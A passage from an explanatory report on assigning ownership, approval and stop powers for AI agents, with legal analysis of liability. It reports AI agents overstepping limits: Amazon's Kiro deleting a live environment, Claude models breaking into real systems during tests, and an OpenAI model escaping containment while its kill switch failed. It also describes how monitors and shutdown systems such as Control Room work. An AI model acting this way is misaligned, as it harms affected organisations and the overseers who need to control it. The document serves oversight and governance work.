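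That is fairer to the researcher, but it also means the company whose model misbehaved investigated the case and judged how serious it was. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and told TechCrunch that it underlined the need for credible third-party verification. In Bovens's terms, Stosz was asking for a better forum to judge the account Anthropic had given.

The problem of many hands fits an earlier set of incidents much better. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the tests connected to the internet. Each company could easily have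 assumed that the other had blocked internet access.

Anthropic first found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. It found a fourth only in August, in records that its own search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff came across these records while assembling material to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

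In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in one region. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites four people familiar with the matter, who told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

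In its public reply, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. This is a fair point about access, but it does not explain why the agent chose to delete the environment. The role only made the deletion possible, so "user error" does not rule out "AI error". To find out how much the AI mattered, Amazon would have to ask whether an engineer with the same access would have deleted a live system to fix a problem in it.

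Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that peer review became mandatory only after the incidents. Both accounts can be true if the sign-off rule covered Kiro but not the engineer whose permissions it was using.

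The crumple-zone idea predicts that a company will blame "user error", as Amazon did. Yet Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and trained its staff, and neither measure would make much sense if a single careless engineer had been the whole problem. Managers also influenced how much engineers relied on these tools. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking whether they did.

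Three employees told the paper that another Amazon coding tool had been involved in an earlier outage, but Amazon says the claim of a second event at AWS is "entirely false".

In March 2026, Amazon published another rebuttal, this time about outages in its online shop. Amazon said that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The statement mentions the engineer, the tool and the systems that let the error spread, but not whoever should have kept the wiki up to date. That person may have done more than the engineer to cause the outage.

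Accounts like these can also change before they reach the people who judge them. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that internal Amazon documents first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. The deletion may have been a correction, since Amazon maintains that AI was not the cause. But people at a meeting who see only the final version won't know to ask why it changed.

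The chief executive can put the same questions to the people involved in version 5.4. Priya asked for the release, an administrator gave the agent its access, and the chief executive will have to answer to customers. Sam could have stopped the release, and so could Priya's team by leaving the login warning in the summary. The team has the most to explain because it knew the summaries were incomplete and Sam did not. Sam should explain why security never asked what the agent was leaving out. If the company records the cause as "approver error" and does nothing more, the next approver will get the same kind of summary.

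## Assigning ownership, approval and the power to stop

After the outage, the chief executive had to work out who had set the threshold for a minor warning, who could read the full log and who could have stopped the agent. A company can settle most of this in advance by keeping a few written records and setting rules for who may approve an action and who may stop the agent.

| Part | What it records | Who uses it | How it fails |
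|---|---|---|---|
| Agent register | Every agent, with its purpose, access and owner | Security staff, auditors, anyone who inherits an agent | Teams don't enter new agents or update old entries |
| Accountable owner | The one person who answers for the agent's purpose, limits and results | Senior managers, and anyone the agent has harmed | The owner cannot change or stop the agent |
| Decision-rights table | Who decides each kind of question and whom they must consult | Managers, and whoever writes the agent's instructions | Two rows overlap, or a reorganisation changes one row and misses others |
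| Approval threshold | The size or type of action that needs a person's approval | The systems that carry out the action | Too low, and approvers stop reading; too high, and nobody sees a harmful action coming |
| Action log | Each action, who asked for it, who approved it and which instructions applied | Investigators, auditors, approvers | It leaves out the request, or nobody reads it |
| Escalation route | Whom to tell, how soon, and who is next if they don't reply | Staff who notice a problem | It runs through the person whose decision is in question |
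| Stop procedure | Who may stop the agent, what the stop covers and who may restart it | Staff on duty, monitoring software | Nobody tries it before an emergency |

The company needs to list its agents in a register before it can assign each one an owner. An identity directory supplies only part of that list, because an agent that logs in with Priya's password appears there as Priya. To find the missing agents, the company could take fifty automated changes from its deployment and payment logs and check whether the register includes the agent that made each one.

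The log entry that companies are most likely to forget is the version of the agent's instructions. With that entry, the chief executive could have seen within minutes that the login warning was missing because of a rule from the spring.

### Setting an approval threshold

One way to set a threshold is to compare what an approval costs with what it saves. An approval is worth having when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

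Here *p* is the chance that the action is faulty, *d* is the share of faults the approver catches, *L* is the loss from a fault that gets through and *c* is the cost of the approver's time.

Suppose one release in fifty has a serious fault, each fault costs €50,000 and Sam catches half of them. Sam's approval then saves an average of €500 per release, for perhaps €15 of Sam's time. If one text fix in a thousand is faulty and each fault costs €2,000, Sam's approval saves an average of €1 per fix, which is less than the €15 it costs.

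The formula overstates the value of extra approvals, because *d* falls as requests pile up. Suppose the company sends Sam 150 text fixes a week as a precaution, and the extra reading cuts the share of faulty releases Sam catches from a half to a fifth. Sam's review of each release is then worth €300 less. With four releases a week, the company loses €1,200 to gain €150, before paying for Sam's time. The figures are invented, but the effect is the prompt fatigue that South and colleagues warned about.

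Splitting an action into smaller ones can also keep it below an approval threshold. If Ana must approve any hosting order above €5,000, two orders of €3,000 will go through without her, whether or not anyone meant to avoid the limit. For spending, a limit on the monthly total prevents this.

It is harder to set a total for other kinds of action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that tracks the full run of actions and can pause a session and prompt the user to take a closer look. An equivalent rule might pause the release agent after it has retried a blocked deployment three times, even if each attempt is harmless.

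### The release agent's decision rights

A decision-rights table names one accountable person for each decision. Others may do the work or give advice, as in the RACI (responsible, accountable, consulted and informed) charts that project managers use.

| Decision | Accountable before | Accountable after | Must consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and target dates | Priya | Priya | Sam, Ana |
| Security checks a version must pass | Sam | Sam | Priya |
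| Extra hosting cost | Ana | Ana | Priya |
| Whether a version goes live | Priya | Sam | Priya |
| Which small changes need no separate approval | Priya | Sam | Priya |
| What the agent's release summary must include | Priya | Sam | Priya |
| Restarting deployments after a stop | Priya | Sam | Priya, Ana |
| The agent's purpose, access and continued use | Priya | Priya | Sam, Ana |
| Changes to this table | Chief executive | Chief executive | Priya, Sam, Ana |

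The chief executive's email changed only one of these rows, whether a version goes live. The rows for what the summary leaves out, small changes and restarts should have changed at the same time. Priya's team could safely decide what the summary left out while Priya was reading it, but not once Sam was. Small changes and restarts depend on release approval in a similar way, and the standing approval stayed in force until 16 November because nobody had updated those rows.

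Priya stays the accountable owner because the agent still mainly serves the product team. If most of its work became security checks, Sam would be the better owner.

The table also needs a rule for the day when Priya wants to ship and Sam refuses:

1. The version stays off the live product, and the agent waits.
2. Sam gives a written reason within four working hours.
3. Priya may appeal to the chief executive, or to a named deputy if the chief executive is away, who decides by the end of the next working day.
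4. If the chief executive overrules Sam, the chief executive answers for that release, and the log records this.
5. If they disagree about which row applies, the agent follows the stricter one until the chief executive rules.

The fourth step matters most to Sam because, without it, the chief executive could push a version through and still leave Sam's name on the approval. The second step protects Priya, because Priya's engineers can fix a version when they know why it was refused.

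### Three lines of defence

So far, the people who use the agent are also the people who check it. Banks and many other companies add further checks under a scheme called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this scheme to companies that develop AI. Operating teams provide the product and manage its risks. Risk and compliance staff help them manage those risks, and monitor and challenge how they do it. Internal audit checks the work of both groups and reports to the board, independently of management.

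Schuett would give day-to-day responsibility in an AI company to the managers of individual products or the leaders of research projects, and ultimate responsibility to an executive such as the chief technology officer. He thinks splitting that top role between two executives is often a mistake because it dilutes responsibility. A chief risk officer would be the single point of accountability for the risk management process. Large technology companies mostly had internal audit teams already and needed to have them audit AI, while research laboratories usually had no such team and needed to create one.

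Schuett places a legal team that only advises with risk and compliance, but one with the power to decide with the operating teams. By that test, the reorganisation changed Sam's position as well as Priya's. Sam used to set standards and challenge Priya's releases. Now Sam decides on releases, so somebody else has to challenge them. In a company of this size, that might be a compliance manager who samples ten approvals a month and compares each summary with its log. An internal auditor would check whether the compliance manager ever finds problems, and whether the decision-rights table matches what people do.

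Schuett thinks one of the best arguments for the scheme is that internal auditors can find risk controls that look good on paper but don't work. The scheme could also expose gaps, including cases where two teams each assume the other is handling a risk. That may be how Anthropic and its testing partner came to leave the cybersecurity tests connected to the internet. An auditor might have found the gap by asking both companies for proof that the connection was closed, but only if the audit covered the partner too.

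Critics of the scheme argue that operating teams may earn more by taking risks than by reducing them, and that risk staff may be too close to those teams or lack the skill to challenge them. Schuett also cites the worry that risk staff may not realise they see only what the operating team chooses to show them, which was Sam's position before the outage. Another criticism is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but thinks they apply to poor versions of the scheme, not to the scheme itself. That defence is hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on a poor version.

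### What three frameworks ask for

Companies that don't want to design all this themselves can start from a published framework. Three directly address who is responsible, and each takes a different approach.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and processes an organisation uses to run its AI. Top management must assign the relevant responsibilities and authorities and make them known. The standard also calls for a way to report concerns and for a division of responsibilities between the organisation and its suppliers, partners and customers. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation complies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach, which does not mean that OpenAI is certified.

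NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has no certificate. It recommends that organisations document roles and lines of communication, keep an inventory of their AI systems and have executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It also recommends assigning responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A draft playbook for the framework suggested using the three lines of defence or something similar but, as Schuett points out, did not explain how.

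Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is also voluntary, and is the only one of the three written specifically for agents. It divides responsibilities among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff, users and outside suppliers. It also asks organisations to define when a person must approve an agent's action, particularly if the action is hard to reverse, and warns that people may trust a system too readily because it has been reliable.

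For the software company, ISO/IEC 42001 is strongest on ensuring that somebody has assigned release approval, and an auditor could ask to see the record. NIST's framework puts more weight on the executive who accepts the risk and on the off switch. Singapore's comes closest to addressing the approval threshold. All three leave the organisation to decide whether the head of product or the head of security has the final say when they disagree about version 5.4. That is reasonable, but it means a company could follow all three and still have a bad decision-rights table.

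### How AI laboratories approve and stop their own systems

The companies that build the most capable models have had to work out similar arrangements, and OpenAI has published more than most about its own after a run of incidents in 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Unlike chief executive Sam Altman, the advisers have no veto, but this makes it clear who is accountable if leadership rejects their advice. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules.

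OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, sets out three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before staff can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. A company could introduce a release agent the same way. It might let the agent plan releases for a month, then deploy text fixes, then whole versions, and check at each step that the agent, the log and the stop procedure all work.

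OpenAI also wants structured safety documents before it continues any large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. The company calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A short safety case seems feasible for a release agent, which is much simpler. The claim might be that no version goes live without Sam's approval, and the evidence would be the deployment system's settings and the results of forty attempts to get an unapproved version past it.

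eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August on an OpenAI rule that work should halt unless someone shows within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Stopping is the default, so a slow reply cannot keep a dangerous job running. On 20 September, a research model found a way out of its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

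People noticed the problem quickly, and the delay came between the alert and the stop, so faster detection would have helped very little. Whoever acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the shutdown was working, although TechSpot doesn't explain the delay. A good procedure would have that person confirm that the job had ended, not just that the message had arrived.

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for halting research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system is connected to every research job that runs a model and halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the mechanism as a permission check. A monitor sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue, and refuses. The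 delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software caches recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. The release agent has the same weakness when it looks up its approver too rarely, but its delay is measured in hours or days.

Control Room also fails closed, so the jobs it covers get no more output if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. This suits research, where an interruption mainly causes delay. It would suit the release agent less well during an outage, when the agent may be the quickest way to restore the previous version.

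A company that uses OpenAI's models can't rely on Control Room to stop its own agents, because Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, and OpenAI's customer services have separate arrangements. Cutting off a model's output also doesn't recall a command the model has already sent. If the release agent started a deployment ten seconds before Sam pressed stop, the deployment system would finish the job. Sam's stop therefore has to reach the deployment system as well and cancel anything waiting in its queue.

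Restarting work needs as much care as stopping it. After pausing its work in August, OpenAI reviewed jobs one by one before resuming them, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The software company could let anyone on duty stop deployments, since an unnecessary stop usually delays work by an hour or two, but require Sam's approval to restart them.

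OpenAI has an escalation route for incidents that it may need to make public. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case. The company aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready, or twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer. Staff who think an incident should be public but have been overruled can go to senior leadership. EconoTimes reports that by November such disagreements went to the Safety Advisory Group. Both routes take the question past the manager who first refused, but neither takes it outside the company.

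### An outside check on internal claims

In most of this, the company describes and judges its own controls, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic has let METR, an independent evaluator, review parts of its risk reports, and the reviews show how much depends on the terms of the review.

METR has reached different verdicts on Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August edition's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities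 were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. An outside reviewer can thus accept a company's conclusion while rejecting much of its reasoning. This is useful to a board, because a conclusion that rests on limited abilities will stop holding as the models improve.

The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change. But the veto makes a favourable review harder to interpret, because readers can't tell whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one.

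Access has since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis these staff publish. In November, METR drew on extensive non-public data in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

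However, Anthropic kept a right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

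In Bovens's terms, METR is a forum that can question and judge but has little power to impose consequences beyond embarrassing a company, and it cannot stop a model. The software company's internal auditor would be in much the same position, except that a board can act on the auditor's findings.

### When the owner is a scapegoat

Naming one accountable owner can make that person the default target for blame when a release fails, and the other people who shaped the decision may feel less responsible for it. The owner then becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. This is especially likely when a company names junior managers as the owners of its agents.

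The usual reply is that ownership must come with the means to exercise it. The owner needs access to the full log and the agent's settings, enough time to review them, and the power to change or stop the agent. A company can check each of these. If Priya owns 25 agents and has two hours a week for them, each gets less than five minutes, which is not enough to read a log. If Priya asks for a longer test and Ana refuses to pay for it, the register should show that Priya asked. If Priya needs three signatures to stop an agent, Priya doesn't have the power an owner needs.

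This answers most of the objection, but people judging an accident afterwards may still blame the owner whatever the records show, and senior managers can pass ownership down to someone who will not dare to use the stop button. One safeguard is a right to hand ownership back. If an owner states in writing that they can no longer answer for an agent, it stops changing live systems until someone else accepts ownership. An executive who wants the agent running again then has to find a willing owner or become the owner themselves.

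Having no named owner is a poor alternative. It spares one person, but after version 5.4 nobody would have had a clear duty to fix the summary.

There is little evidence on whether any of these arrangements reduces harm. In a 2015 survey cited by Schuett, 75% of internal audit professionals familiar with the three lines of defence said their organisation followed the scheme, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence concerned internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but their perceptions may not match the actual change in risk. AI companies' policies have also converged on some features. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and provisions for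 accountability among them, but the companies may have copied one another without evidence that these features reduce harm.

Schuett thinks randomised trials of such arrangements are not feasible. He is probably right about trials of whole companies, but a company with 200 agents could put half of them under a single owner and the other half under a committee, then run unannounced drills and time how long each agent takes to stop. The company would learn a good deal about stopping speed but little about harm. If one agent in a hundred causes a serious incident each year, a one-year trial would produce about two incidents, far too few to show which arrangement was safer.

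## What the law asks of organisations that use AI

A decision-rights table binds only the company's own staff. A supplier whose booking the company cancels, or a customer who loses access to an account, has probably never seen it. If either sues, a court has to decide whether the company is liable for what its AI agent did. Courts have decided this question about human agents for centuries.

### What an agent can commit its principal to

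The standard US summary of agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. It describes an agent as someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Countries outside the common-law tradition, such as Germany, have comparable rules under other names.

Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do and what the agent can reasonably understand those instructions to include. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a principal who allows an agent $100 to have a document delivered overnight. The agent may choose the courier because the principal didn't choose one. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

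Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that someone may act for the principal. Riedl and Desai mention job titles, business cards and email signatures as sources of this belief. If a company lets someone sign as vice-president of operations, a seller can rely on the title, and the company may have to honour a contract that it had privately forbidden. The company bears the risk that such signs are wrong because it controls them.

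An employer is also liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, the employer has to compensate the cyclist. A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. This last rule is the easiest to carry over to AI because it concerns the company's conduct and doesn't depend on what the software is.

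### Whether software can be an agent

According to the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent in law. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", much like a typewriter. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out that the Restatement qualifies this with the words "at present" and cites only one article in support. Scholars who disagree with the Restatement argue that agency law already expects agents, unlike tools, to use discretion and sometimes depart from their instructions.

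Riedl and Desai think agency law can guide the design of AI agents, but they accept that these differ from human agents. The law disciplines human agents by making them pay or, at worst, sending them to prison, whereas software cannot pay. Kolt also uses agency law to analyse the problems, but does not argue that courts should apply it directly.

Some critics think the analogy is harmful. Matthew Oliver, a philosopher whom Kolt quotes, warns that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has over the agent. A company could then reduce its liability by supervising its software less. Simon Chesterman adds that a principal isn't liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, and the worst AI failures are likely to be of that kind. If the release agent wiped a customer's data while doing something nobody had asked for, the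 company could argue that the agent had exceeded its authority, which it could hardly argue about a script.

Treating the agent as a tool therefore removes one way for a company to avoid liability but creates another. If a human release manager carelessly misreads a test log, the employer is liable even if it wasn't careless itself. If software misreads the log, the customer may have to prove that the company was careless in choosing or supervising it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. That seems right, and it is a better test for a liability rule than whether software resembles an employee.

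### A booking that Priya could no longer approve

Suppose that on 5 November, three days after the right to approve releases passed to Sam, the release agent also asks Priya about version 6.0 and again treats her friendly reply as approval. It then books an outside support firm for €18,000 to answer customers' calls on launch day, 26 November. The right to approve releases had always included the right to book this firm. Sam refuses the release and the company cancels the booking, but the firm has turned away other work and wants to be paid.

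In law, the firm's customer is the company, and Priya, Sam and Ana are all agents of that one principal. Priya had no actual authority to approve the booking and knew it. If a court treated the software itself as an agent, it would have to decide whether the software had notice, because under the Restatement, withdrawing an agent's authority takes effect only once the agent has notice. The chief executive's email may have been in a mailbox the release agent could read, but Kolt notes that what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question.

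Apparent authority avoids most of this because it depends on what the support firm could reasonably believe. The agent had booked the firm for a year from a company address, using Priya's name and title, and the company had paid every invoice. Nobody told the firm about the reorganisation. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority, so the firm would probably win. It would have to deduct any costs it saved by not doing the work.

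| Change to the facts | Effect on the firm's claim |
|---|---|
| On 2 November the company told its suppliers that Sam now approves releases | Much weaker, because the firm knew |
| The firm was new, and its only evidence was the agent's own statement that it had authority | Weaker, because the belief must come from something the company did |
| The booking was for €180,000 | Weaker, because a careful supplier would have checked |
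| The company's website told suppliers to book through the agent | Stronger |

The company could not avoid the contract by arguing that no human made the booking. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did.

Riedl and Desai expect existing payment systems to catch many mistakes in online shopping, since a card company can refuse or reverse a payment. They see more risk where an agent can make promises before any such check. The support firm's booking is an example, because the agent made it by email three weeks before anyone had to pay. A human agent who exceeds their authority can also be liable to the third party, but software can't be, so the firm can bring a claim only against the company or, less plausibly, against Priya.

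When a company moves approval rights, it should tell the outsiders who rely on them on the same day it tells its staff. This message, shown in the first row of the table, is the easiest precaution.

### What courts have made of the argument

The best-known decision on a company's AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued. Its answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare after flying, and Air Canada refused his claim.

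Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this a "remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

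Moffatt won because the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information. The tribunal never had to settle whether the chatbot had authority to offer a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, although Riedl and Desai describe the chatbot as having authorised one. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small. It would still help the support firm, but a court might expect a business to check an odd message more carefully than a grieving traveller would.

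*Mobley v. Workday* concerns agency law more directly. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and none of them hired him. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. US discrimination statutes also cover an employer's "agent", so the judge had to decide whether a software vendor could be one.

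In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that Workday could be sued as an agent of the employers that used its software. By Mobley's account, the employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. The judge contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which only applies a filter the employer chose. One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied, which made it plausible that no human had read the application. The judge rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

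In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a collective action, open to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated. Workday denies that it did and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

The "agent" in this case is Workday itself, a company that can consent, be sued and pay, rather than its software. The ruling suggests that a vendor takes on more risk as its product takes over more of the decision, which is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Workday remained in the case even though the employers still had the formal right to hire.

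### People the AI Act wants in charge

These cases arise after someone has suffered a loss, but the European Union's AI Act also tries to settle in advance who must oversee the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, meaning organisations that use such a system under their own authority, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

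They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing an AI system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The duty falls mainly on the provider, who has to build the system so that they can do these things.

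None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
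| Safety parts of regulated products, and some products themselves (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the model inside an agent counts as such a change. If it does, an agent whose supplier updates the model every few months could soon lose its exemption.

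The release agent is probably not high-risk, since planning software releases isn't among the listed uses. It could become high-risk without anyone noticing if the company started using it to choose which engineers work on Saturday, based on how often their past code has failed. Annex III covers systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour. The company may then count as the provider, with much heavier duties, because it changed the agent's purpose. The amended Article 25 obliges the original provider to help with documents and testing access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. If the supplier's terms include that restriction, the company could have to meet its new duties without the supplier's help.

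An organisation needs a written reason for the classification and for its choice of overseer. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, companies asked about oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. The chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether anyone can read the log or stop the system.

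If the release agent were high-risk, the reorganisation would have created a gap in oversight in one morning. Any records naming Priya as the overseer of releases would have been out of date, because she still had the competence but no longer the authority. Sam had the authority but didn't know before the outage that the summaries left out warnings. A junior engineer ordered to sign whatever passes the tests would most clearly fail the requirement. Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff, so the company could split oversight between Priya and Sam, provided that whoever watches the agent can also intervene.

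Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies whatever the risk class. It used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July they need only take measures to help staff develop it, and the European Union states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. A short course for Priya, Sam and Ana on how the agent's summaries are made might well be enough.

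### One named executive in British finance

Fines under the AI Act fall on the organisation, not on the person overseeing the system. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Britain's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, goes further by making individuals answerable to the regulator.

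Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, which the firm must update when those responsibilities change significantly. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager if it can show that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The regime has no separate role for AI. The chief operations executive is usually responsible for a firm's systems, and other senior managers are responsible for how their own areas use them.

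In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier properly, and had relied too readily on the supplier's assurance that it was ready. An executive who approves a release based on an AI agent's summary is in much the same position, although the TSB case didn't involve AI.

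The regime also covers changes of role, which the AI Act hardly addresses. Banks and the largest other firms must take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information needed to do the job. In such a firm, Sam could have expected a handover note on the day approval moved, and a competent note would have mentioned the threshold for minor warnings. The invented software company isn't a financial firm and has no such duty to Sam, but it could adopt the same practice with very little effort.

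Personal liability may lead executives who fear a fine to refuse useful systems, or to collect paperwork that shows diligence without taking any more care. The requirement of reasonable steps limits this, because a manager who chose a system carefully and checked it can avoid liability if it fails.

### Autonomy as an excuse

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a customer sued in California over version 5.4, neither the software company nor the supplier of its model could use that defence.

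AB 316 doesn't make either of them liable. The customer still has to prove the rest of the case, and defendants may dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame each other. A company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided, but it can still make most of Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines by saying that nobody could have expected the harm.

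Kolt doubts that foreseeability is a suitable limit for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. The company could have foreseen the general kind of harm but not the precise login fault, and a court could apply the test to either. If courts require companies to have foreseen the precise fault, AB 316 will change little.

California's own suit against OpenAI may test this. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The complaint was filed only three weeks ago, and its allegations do not settle what the law requires. The case also concerns a developer testing its own models,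 so even a clear win for the state would be less relevant to a company that only uses such models.

### Who ends up with the bill

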